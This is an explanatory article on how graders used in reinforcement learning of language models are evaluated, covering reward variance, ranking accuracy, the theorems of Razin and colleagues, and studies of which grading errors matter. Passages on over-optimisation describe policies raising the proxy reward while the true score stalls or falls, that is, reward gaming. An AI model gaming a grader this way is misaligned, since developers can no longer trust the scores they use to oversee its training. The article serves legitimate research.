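# Judging reward signals relative to the model they train

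## What graders do in training and how they are usually tested

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text, and much of its behaviour from a later stage called reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model answers prompts, a *grader* scores the answers, and training changes the model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. The grader can be a person, another AI model, or a program that compares each answer with an answer key.

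The model learns whatever earns a high score, so developers test graders before they rely on them. Researchers usually assemble a fixed set of answers whose quality they know, run many graders over the set, and rank the graders by how often they judge the answers correctly. When they rank graders this way, they treat quality as a property of the grader alone, though it may also depend on the model being trained.

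### The training loop

A model given a mathematics problem assigns a probability to every possible string of text. Each attempt is sampled from that distribution, so eight attempts may produce eight different solutions. The *policy* is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The grader scores each solution, normally with one number for the whole response, regardless of length. For example, it might give three of the eight solutions a 1 and the other five a 0.

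Training then uses the scores to update the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, splits the update in *policy-gradient* training into two factors. The first is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make a particular output more likely. The second is a number for how good that output was. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative number moves them the opposite way. For this number, most methods use the *advantage*, which compares an output's score with an average. Here the average is 0.375, so each accepted solution has an advantage of +0.625 and each rejected one −0.375 (some methods rescale these further). The model becomes slightly more likely to write solutions like the three accepted ones and slightly less likely to write solutions like the five rejected ones. The process then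 repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches.

The changed policy produces the next batch of solutions, so during training, a grader scores the outputs of one model as it is at that moment. These outputs are called *on-policy*, while outputs from other models or from people are called *off-policy*. However, to keep hardware busy in large runs, developers let some outputs come from a slightly older version of the model.

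### Four kinds of grader

Ideally developers would train on the *ground truth reward*, the score an output deserves by the standard they care about. The rules of chess determine who won, but there is no such rule for scoring an explanation of inflation. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the task designer has to craft the reward even where the environment supplies everything else. The designer ends up with a *proxy reward*, the score the grader gives, which training uses in place of the ground truth reward.

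Human raters score outputs or pick the better of two. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) model this feedback as a function of the person, the output and random noise, where the outputs come from the model being trained. Human raters are slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that one human judgment costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

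For that reason, human judgments mostly reach the policy through a *reward model*, a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single score. Developers train it on pairs of outputs in which a rater preferred one. In the standard form, the predicted probability that output 1 beats output 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction.

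An *AI judge* is a language model that reads instructions and then rates an output or compares two, with or without written reasoning. The instructions may include a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that one prompt. A *verifier* marks an output correct or incorrect. It may be a model, a test suite that runs a program, or code that checks a final answer against a key.

One training run can use several graders. According to Lambert, the last reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, combined verifiers for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. All of these graders, including verifiers, are proxies, since a program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on an input the tests don't cover.

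### What training maximises

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the standard objective as

$$\phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π_θ for the policy, S for the set of training prompts and r for the proxy reward. The outer average is over prompts, and the inner one is over the grader's scores for outputs y, weighted by how often the policy produces each output. Policy-gradient training adjusts θ to increase the result.

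The second term penalizes the policy for moving too far from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of π_ref. Software estimates it by sampling outputs from the current policy and taking the logarithm of the ratio of each output's current probability to its probability under π_ref. An output that has become eight times as likely contributes ln 8, about 2.1. With λ set to 0.05, this lowers the reward by about 0.1. The penalty is largest for outputs that the policy now writes often and the starting model would almost never have written.

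The penalty helps preserve abilities the model already had. If raters judged the starting model's outputs, it also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Many developers of reasoning models drop the penalty anyway. Lambert names Magistral and Skywork OR-1 as examples, and links the choice to longer training runs and rewards that are harder to exploit. Without the penalty, the policy can explore further, and the grader has to score whatever outputs it produces.

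The formula includes neither the ground truth reward nor any output that the policy never produces. If a policy writes only Python, a grader's poor scoring of sonnets does not affect the policy's training.

Graders can also be used without changing the model's parameters. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model produces n outputs to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling is similar, but it then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring outputs. Best-of-n applies the grader to users' prompts, while policy-gradient training applies it to prompts from a training set. In both cases, the grader scores outputs from one particular model.

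### Ranking accuracy and the pairs behind it

The standard measure of a reward model is *ranking accuracy*, the share of output pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues define it, for a prompt x, as

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))=\mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

where r_G is the ground truth reward and the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the two signs agree and 0 when they differ. A tie has sign zero, so a grader that gives equal scores to a good output and a bad one gets that pair wrong. Accuracy over many prompts is the average. The measure looks at order only: a grader that separates good from bad by a hair scores the same as one that separates them widely, although the spread of scores (the *reward variance*) affects how fast a policy learns.

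The subscript 𝒟 is the distribution from which the pairs come, and the expectation has no value without it. A reward model's accuracy is therefore defined only for a particular distribution of pairs. In training, the pairs that matter are the policy's own outputs to the training prompts. Published accuracy figures are measured on pairs from another source, and Razin and colleagues warn that these figures may mislead when the two sets of pairs differ substantially.

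*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how its builders chose such pairs for a widely applicable benchmark. They narrowed about 3,000 prompts to 1,865 and collected answers from 20 models and from people. For most prompts the grader must find the one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. Some of the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes. In the factuality portion the builders also told models to insert subtle errors, and they kept an answer only when two AI judges agreed on whether it was accurate. In another portion they altered the user's request slightly and used the replies to the altered request as the wrong answers. The mathematics portion consists of problems for which they could assemble one correct solution and three incorrect ones. The final score is an unweighted average over six domains, so a prompt in the smallest domain (102 prompts)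 counts almost five times as much as one in the largest (495).

These decisions are sensible for a general exam, but each also determines part of 𝒟. Discarding answers on which two judges disagree probably removes some of the hardest ones to grade. The one-in-four format fixes the share of right answers at 25%, whatever it would be for a given policy. Errors that a model was asked to produce may look little like those of the model about to be trained.

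Some tests come closer to the conditions of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) drew answers from four named models, including Llama-3-8B and Claude 3 Haiku, and reported each reward model's results separately for each one. Developers who need a grader for a specific run can test candidates on answers from their own model. *QED-Nano* (2026), on teaching a 4-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs, describes both a fixed grading benchmark and a custom one. The custom benchmark used 60 problems from the training corpus, with solutions from the base model and a larger Qwen model. The developers used it to choose their grader because it was closer to what the grader would have to grade in training. The reference grades came from Gemini 3 Pro, so the developers were measuring agreement with a stronger AI model. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on training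 with rubrics, compared five candidate graders on 40 responses from its base policy.

Both of those tests cover the model only before training has changed it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check its grader on all 25,600 outputs that the policy produced during a training run. The grader held up throughout, and its average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. A grader that performs well on one set of outputs can also perform well on another, but a fixed benchmark can't show when it will.

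### One grader, two models

An invented example shows how much the choice of outputs can matter. The grader is a verifier that accepts every correct answer and rejects every obvious error. It also accepts every polished error, which is a wrong answer with tidy notation and the flaw buried in the middle. Model W is right 40% of the time, and 10% of its errors are polished. Model S is stronger and is right 70% of the time, but 80% of its errors are polished.

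| Per 100 answers | Model W | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 40 | 70 |
| Obvious errors, rejected | 54 | 6 |
| Polished errors, accepted | 6 | 24 |
| Grader's accuracy | 94% | 76% |
| False-acceptance rate | 10% (6 of 60) | 80% (24 of 30) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers on which the verdict is right. The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. It differs between the two models by a factor of eight, even though both columns use the same grader. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model, that the grader orders correctly. It does so unless the wrong answer is polished, in which case it reports a tie, so its ranking accuracy is 90% on W and 20% on S.

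The grader is also more useful with model W than with model S. If a user samples many answers and keeps one that the grader accepts, the chance that it is correct rises from 40% to 87% with model W (40 of 46 accepted answers). With model S it rises only from 70% to 74% (70 of 94), which hardly justifies the extra computation. On a benchmark with equal numbers of answers from both models, the grader would have an accuracy of 85% and a false-acceptance rate of one third, but neither figure would be right for either model. The grader would get a perfect score on a benchmark whose wrong answers were all obvious.

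The example is built so that the stronger model makes more polished errors. Real models may not follow that pattern, and a grader with a different weakness could do better on S than on W.

An ordinary benchmark can still describe this grader, which accepts 0% of obvious errors and 100% of polished ones, whichever policy wrote them. If the benchmark reports both rates, developers can weight them by the mix of errors their own policy makes. This works as long as someone can list the relevant kinds of error in advance and measure the grader on each. It works less well if the list is long or unknown, or if training changes the mix, because developers would then have to keep checking the policy's outputs to find out how good the grader is. This leaves open whether grader quality is a property of the grader alone or of the grader and the policy together.

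## Why a grader can teach one model and not another

In the example of models W and S, the verifier did worse on S because S made more of the errors that the verifier misses. A grader can also fail a particular model even when it ranks all of that model's outputs correctly. Policy-gradient training relies on differences between scores, so a model learns very little from a grader that gives nearly the same score to everything the model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that this slows learning however accurate the grader is, and they tested the result on small language models.

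### Reward variance

The central quantity in their proofs is *reward variance*. For one prompt x, it is the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs sampled independently from the policy. The subscript specifies the policy because a grader's reward variance is defined only for a particular policy.

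Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often. Grader A scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Grader B puts them in the same order but scores them 0.497, 0.499, 0.501 and 0.503. The two graders have the same ranking accuracy, but A's reward variance is 0.05 and B's is 0.000005, which is 10,000 times smaller.

When a verifier gives only 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs it accepts. The variance peaks at 0.25, when the verifier accepts half of the outputs. The verifier in the example accepts 46% of W's answers and 94% of S's, so the variance is 0.248 on W and 0.056 on S.

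S is right only 70% of the time, so a perfect verifier's rewards would have a variance of 0.21. The actual verifier's rewards have a variance of only 0.056, mostly because it accepts polished errors. A variance that low would be harmless if S really were right 94% of the time, since a perfect verifier would then produce the same variance and S would have little left to learn.

### From similar scores to a small gradient

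For one prompt, leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big]$$

where r̄(x) is the policy's mean score. The last factor is the direction that makes output y more likely, and the difference in brackets is its advantage. If every likely output scores close to the mean, every likely output has an advantage close to zero. An unlikely output may have a large advantage, but its low probability shrinks its contribution.

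*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes this intuition precise by proving that the gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the variance of the scores. The proof picks a distance c and splits the outputs into those that score within c of the mean and those that score further away. The contribution of the nearby outputs is at most proportional to c. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, caps the probability of the distant outputs at the variance divided by c². A smaller c tightens the first limit and loosens the second. The best compromise sets c in proportion to the cube root of the variance, which gives the bound.

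The same paper extends the result to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. It also explains why Adam, the usual optimiser, does not solve the problem. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with low variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

Three of the seven text-generation datasets the team examined had many prompts with near-zero reward variance and poor average reward. A short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, reduced the number of such prompts. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Fine-tuning changed the policy but not the grader, and the policy could then learn from scores that had been nearly useless to it.

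### How slow training must be

A gradient that starts small might still grow quickly. In the 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a long time. Theorem 1 makes this precise:

$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x')}[r(x',y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

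Here t_γ is the training time until the policy's expected reward on a chosen prompt has risen by γ, and π_θ(0) is the starting policy. The expression in brackets is the proxy reward's variance, averaged over the training prompts. If that average falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound holds whether γ measures a rise in the proxy reward or the ground truth reward, because a policy whose parameters have barely changed still behaves much as it did at the start.

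The theorem covers any model that writes text token by token and uses the softmax function to turn its internal numbers into probabilities, as standard language models do. It assumes *gradient flow*, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

The theorem shows that less variance means a longer minimum time, but this is a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning. The bound is also too loose to predict a number of training steps, because the constant C includes a factor of 1/(8L²), where L is the maximum output length. At the 512-token limit in the team's experiments, 8L² is about 2.1 million.

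### Groups with identical scores

Actual training estimates the gradient from a handful of samples. In GRPO, a common method for reasoning models, the software samples a group of outputs for each prompt and divides their advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this does to pass-or-fail scores. If the verifier accepts k of the G outputs in a group, the update for that prompt is

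$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

where s̄₊ is the average direction that makes the accepted outputs more likely and s̄₋ is the same for the rejected ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of eight, it is 0.5 when the verifier accepts four outputs and 0.33 when it accepts seven. When it accepts all eight or none, there is nothing to compare and the prompt contributes no update.

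The chance that all the scores in a group are identical is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For W this is 0.46⁸ + 0.54⁸, or about 1%. For S it is 0.94⁸ + 0.06⁸, or about 61%, so a developer who trains S with this verifier would generate and grade about three in five groups without any benefit to the model. Averaged over all groups, the factor in front of the update is 0.46 for W and 0.14 for S. With a perfect verifier, only about 6% of S's groups would have identical scores.

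These figures are for prompts that are all equally hard for the model. Any variation in difficulty would raise them, because very easy and very hard prompts produce the most groups with identical scores. Bay and Yearick calculated the share of such groups for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% would have identical scores. With groups of 64, the share would still be 17%, partly because the model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never. When they simulated training with simple one-parameter policies, the share rose towards 100% as the policies mastered their prompts. The same verifier therefore produces less signal as a policy improves.

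*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a training experiment on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the update.

Theorem 1 concerns the gradient without GRPO's division, so it does not carry over directly to GRPO with finely graded scores. Grader B's scores have a tiny spread, but dividing by that spread gives exactly the same advantages as grader A's. However, division cannot separate outputs with equal scores, and if B's tiny differences contain random error, division magnifies the error along with the signal.

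### A perfectly accurate grader can be slow

In Theorem 2, Razin and colleagues take any starting policy and construct two graders for it, one that orders every pair of outputs correctly and one that gets almost every pair wrong. The policy's ground truth reward can take arbitrarily long to rise under the accurate grader, but it rises within a fixed time limit under the inaccurate one.

The accurate grader's scores all lie between 0 and 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large. Their variance is therefore at most 1/T², and the time the model needs to improve grows at least in proportion to T. The inaccurate grader gives a score of 1 to a single good output and much lower scores to everything else, in the wrong order. It can only rank a pair correctly if the pair includes the good output. With 1,000 possible outputs, that is about 0.2% of pairs, so its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Training still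 works because the output that stands out is good and its probability grows quickly.

The proof assumes a *tabular* policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each output to each prompt. Unlike a neural network, such a policy learns nothing about one answer from the score of a similar one. The guarantee for the inaccurate grader is also weaker than it may sound, because its time limit is inversely proportional to the good output's starting probability, which is tiny for any particular text of several hundred words.

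The full version of the theorem holds for almost any two levels of accuracy, measured on any distribution of pairs, so testing accuracy on the policy's own outputs doesn't remove the problem. But the slow grader in this proof has low variance for every policy, so it teaches every model poorly, and someone could discover that without choosing a model first. Theorem 2 therefore shows that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a grader, but not that the best grader depends on the policy.

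### Opposite rankings for different policies

Theorem 3 can be illustrated with a problem that has two good solutions, one algebraic and one geometric. Grader 1 scores the algebraic solution 1 and everything else −1. Grader 2 scores the geometric solution 1 and everything else −1. Policies in one family write the algebraic solution with at least some fixed probability and the geometric one with probability at most 1/T². In the other family, these bounds are reversed.

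If T is 100, an algebraic policy writes the geometric solution at most once in 10,000 attempts. Grader 2 gives −1 to almost everything else it writes, so the variance of its reward is at most 8/T² and the time it takes to improve grows at least in proportion to T. Under grader 1, the same policy improves within a time that doesn't depend on T. Geometric policies improve faster under grader 2 instead. All the policies start with the same expected ground truth reward, so the difference isn't because one family is more capable.

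Theorem 3 assumes gradient flow and tabular policies, as Theorem 2 does. It is an existence proof with two very unusual graders, so it doesn't show how often the better of two real graders depends on the model being trained. In this construction, testing ranking accuracy on the policy's own outputs would normally pick the right grader, because grader 2 gives the algebraic solution the same score as the policy's bad answers. Theorem 3 is therefore a reason to test graders on the policy's outputs, while Theorem 2 is a reason to measure the spread of their scores as well as the order.

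### Six graders for one policy

For their main experiment, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgments would have been expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the *gold grader*, which stands in for the ground truth reward. They then trained five reward models on pairs of answers ranked by ArmoRM. They varied the share of prompts whose pairs came from the Pythia policy from 100% down to 0%, and took the remaining pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models.

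Another grader, the sixth, used ArmoRM's own scores but divided them by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. This kept every pair in the right order but removed most of the spread in scores on those prompts.

| Grader | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
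| 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team first scaled each grader's scores to have a total variance of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variation in a grader's scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts. Training cannot use that part because it compares each answer only with others to the same prompt.

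The training method was RLOO, which resembles GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The accurate grader with low variance raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate graders did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised the gold score more than ArmoRM did, although the gold score was ArmoRM's own score. Over longer runs, gains under the trained reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses, an example of over-optimisation.

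The team repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B under several conditions. The table shows the correlation between each property of a grader and the rise in the gold score after one epoch. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
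| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, other scaling of scores | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, other gold grader | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, other fine-tuning data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance predicted the rise in the proxy reward well in all five experiments, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98, but on its own it predicted the gold score well only in the first. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold score better in all five, though only slightly better in the last. In that experiment, the policy started from a model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models, and the five trained reward models had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference in their results.

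Each correlation covers only six graders. In the main experiment, the five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance and by on-policy accuracy, so they can't show which of the two matters. The contrast depends on the sixth grader, which in effect trained the policy on half of the prompts, so slower training was to be expected. The early lead of a trained reward model over ArmoRM is better evidence, because nobody had altered ArmoRM's scores to slow training.

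### Four public graders for six policies

The second experiment tests Theorem 3's claim that different policies need different graders. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with each of four public reward models, which scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The Instruct policies are ready-made chat models, and the team fine-tuned the others on UltraFeedback. The table shows the rise in the gold score, averaged over three runs. Each column heading includes the grader's RewardBench score.

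| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

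Each of the three smaller policies had a different best grader. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best for Llama-3.2-1B but had the lowest average for the Instruct version. A developer who chose the grader with the highest RewardBench score would have missed about 16% of the possible gain on Pythia-1B and 13% on Llama-3.2-1B. That grader was the best for all three larger policies, though its lead on the last one was within the variation between runs.

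The team also repeated the experiment on the three smaller policies with GRPO. RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its advantage on Llama-3.2-1B, where the differences between all four graders were within the noise. A different reversal appeared under both methods: GRM-Gemma-2-2B was better than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Pythia-1B, but worse for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Under GRPO, Pythia-1B gained 0.131 with GRM-Gemma-2-2B and 0.067 with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, so choosing the wrong grader would have lost about half of the gain.

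Reward variance explains only some of these results. RM-Tulu-V2-8B won on Llama-3.2-1B, where its variance was higher than either GRM model's, and lost on the Instruct version, where its variance was lower than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's. But on Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B won with the lowest variance of the four graders (0.405, against 0.528 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B). Both GRM models had an on-policy accuracy of 70% there, so something about the graders other than variance and accuracy must have mattered. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) looks for an explanation in which outputs a grader scores wrongly.

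A grader with high variance but low accuracy can teach a policy quickly, but much of what the policy learns may have no value by the gold grader's standard. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance on all six policies, and training with it raised the proxy reward, which is the grader's own score, more than training with any other grader did. On Pythia-2.8B, training with RM-Gemma-2B raised the proxy reward by 0.583 and the gold score by only 0.094, while training with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised them by 0.288 and 0.167.

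### How far the findings reach

All of these results describe early training. The correlations were measured when the policy had seen about half of the training prompts, and the runs with public graders made a single pass through them. A grader that trains a policy faster early on may be worse over a longer run. The team also found that policies trained with accurate graders usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy, an advantage that a measure of speed misses.

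The gold grader, ArmoRM, is itself a reward model, so the experiments measure agreement with ArmoRM and count its mistakes as correct. The largest reward model had 8 billion parameters and the largest policy about 3 billion, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The ranking of graders depended on the policy most clearly among the 1-billion-parameter policies. With only two policy sizes tested, it is unclear whether the effect fades as policies grow or whether one grader happened to suit all three of the larger ones.

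Developers have no established remedy for a grader that has low variance on their policy. Multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few samples. In preliminary tests by Razin and colleagues, such scaling did not change the pattern of results. They suggest training reward models to leave wider margins between good and bad outputs. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes an algorithm that adjusts an existing reward model's scores to increase their variance.

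### Why best-of-n is different

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.2 or by 0.002, so the spread of the scores has no effect. Graders A and B would choose the same answer every time. Razin and colleagues prove that for any policy, a grader that orders all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-n, because it always selects the best candidate.

The policy still matters when the grader makes mistakes, as the verifier does far more often on S than on W. But the accurate grader in Theorem 2, from which a policy learns slowly, is perfect for best-of-n. A developer who tested it with best-of-n would see the best possible results and no sign of the slow learning.

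## Which grading errors change what a model learns

Reward variance and accuracy could not explain why GRM-Gemma-2-2B was a better grader for Pythia-1B than GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Shang and colleagues examine which outputs a grader scores wrongly, whereas ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. They prove that some mistakes slow a policy's learning, some barely affect it, and a few speed it up. The same mistake can have any of these effects, depending on the policy.

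### Probability times advantage

Researchers call the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities *logits*. In the simplest version of the team's mathematical model, training changes the logit of output y at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}_t(y)=\pi_{\theta_t}(y)\,\big(r_P(y)-V_P(\theta_t)\big)$$

where r_P is the proxy reward and V_P is the policy's current average score. An output's pull on the policy is therefore its probability times its advantage. If a policy writes an output half of the time and the output scores 0.1 above average, its pull is 0.05. An output that appears once in a thousand attempts has a pull of only 0.001, even if it scores a full point above average.

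Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related identity that holds for any update. An update multiplies each output's probability by some factor, and the change in the average of any fixed trait of the outputs equals the covariance between the trait and that factor. If the trait is the ground truth reward, a grading error can affect its average only by changing those factors.

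### Errors that barely matter

Suppose a policy's average score is 0 and the grader gives a worthless answer −0.5 instead of −1. The answer still has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Ranking accuracy may count this as a mistake, because the worthless answer outranks one that scored −0.7. Shang and colleagues call such errors *benign*. The main exception is an error that gives the best possible answer a below-average score, because training then makes that answer less likely.

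An error is also benign if the policy almost never writes the wrongly graded output. The team proves this even for exact gradients, which take every possible output into account. However, the guarantee weakens quickly with longer training. When feature vectors have length at most 1, the proof requires the output's starting probability to be e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times smaller for each extra unit of training time. A rare bad answer with a very high score can therefore be harmless early in a run and become common later.

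### How a mediocre answer traps a policy

The team's main example has five possible outputs. The best deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8, and the other three deserve −1. At the start, the policy writes the mediocre output half the time and the best one 5% of the time. The table compares a perfectly accurate grader with one that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

| Output | Starting probability | Accurate score | Pull | Score with the error | Pull |
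|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.400 | −1 | −0.050 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.150 | −1 | −0.015 |

With accurate scores, the average score starts at 0 and the mediocre answer's pull is eight times the best answer's. Because softmax probabilities sum to 1, an output becomes more likely only if its pull exceeds the probability-weighted average of all the pulls. That weighted average is 0.135, which is more than the best answer's pull, so the best answer initially becomes less likely despite having the highest score.

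The policy then concentrates on the mediocre answer. If it writes that answer 98% of the time and the best one 1% of the time, the average score is about 0.78 and the best answer's pull is only 0.002, so learning has nearly stopped.

With the error, the average starts at −0.9 and only the best answer has a positive pull, so the policy moves directly towards it. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, who call this a *beneficial* error, the policy reached the best answer sooner with the mistaken grader, and the gap was larger when the best answer started out rarer. Choosing a grader by initial reward variance would have favoured the accurate one (0.82 against 0.19), because its variance collapses only later, when the policy gets stuck.

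### Bad answers with high or middling scores

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. With enough training, the policy may converge to the bad answer, and the ground truth reward falls while the proxy reward rises.

Giving a bad answer even a middling score can also do damage. Suppose the answer with a score of 0.8 in the table is worthless and deserves −1. The pulls are the same as before, so the policy gets stuck on a worthless answer, even though the grader correctly ranks the best answer first. An answer checker that gives 0.8 to a fluent but wrong proof could have this effect on a policy that writes many such proofs.

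*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how grading errors affect a policy trained with GRPO. The agent shops in WebShop, a simulated online store. A language model imitates the store and predicts whether each purchase meets the customer's requirements, and that prediction is the reward. The team replayed 9,216 attempts in the real WebShop program to find the wrong predictions.

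Of the 434 groups of eight attempts that contained an error, 422 had different advantages after correction. In the other 12, all eight predictions were wrong in the same direction, such as eight failures predicted to be successes. Those groups' advantages were zero before and after correction, so the errors had no effect through the reward. In a separate set of tool-use environments, an AI judge and a code-based checker disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 labels, yet 139 of 144 groups had zero advantages under both.

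In WebShop, correcting only the false successes removed 72% to 90% of the total error in the advantages. The team then trained with corrections on a random half of the groups. The agent completed 60.5% of 200 test tasks with false successes corrected, 52.5% with false failures corrected, and 45.0% with no corrections. Correcting both kinds gave 55.0%. It is hard to explain why this was lower than correcting false successes alone, but a 5.5-point difference on 200 tasks could be chance. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, false failures were about twice as common as false successes, so false successes are not always the main problem.

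Mao and colleagues also give an example in which two graders rank three attempts correctly, and so have the same ranking accuracy, but lead training to treat the middle attempt differently. The first grader scores the attempts 0, 0.8 and 1, so the middle one is above the average of 0.6 and training encourages it. The second grader gives the middle attempt 0.2, which lowers the average to 0.4, so training discourages it.

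### The same error with a different policy

Whether it helps to score the mediocre answer −1 depends on the policy's starting probabilities. If the policy writes the best answer 50% of the time and the mediocre one 5% of the time, accurate scores give them pulls of 0.455 and 0.036. The mediocre answer would not overtake the best one even with accurate scores, so the error makes little difference.

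Another policy might practically never write the best answer and split its attempts evenly between mediocre and bad ones. With accurate scores, it could raise its average reward from −0.1 to about 0.8. The error that helped the original policy harms this one, because everything it writes scores −1 and it learns nothing.

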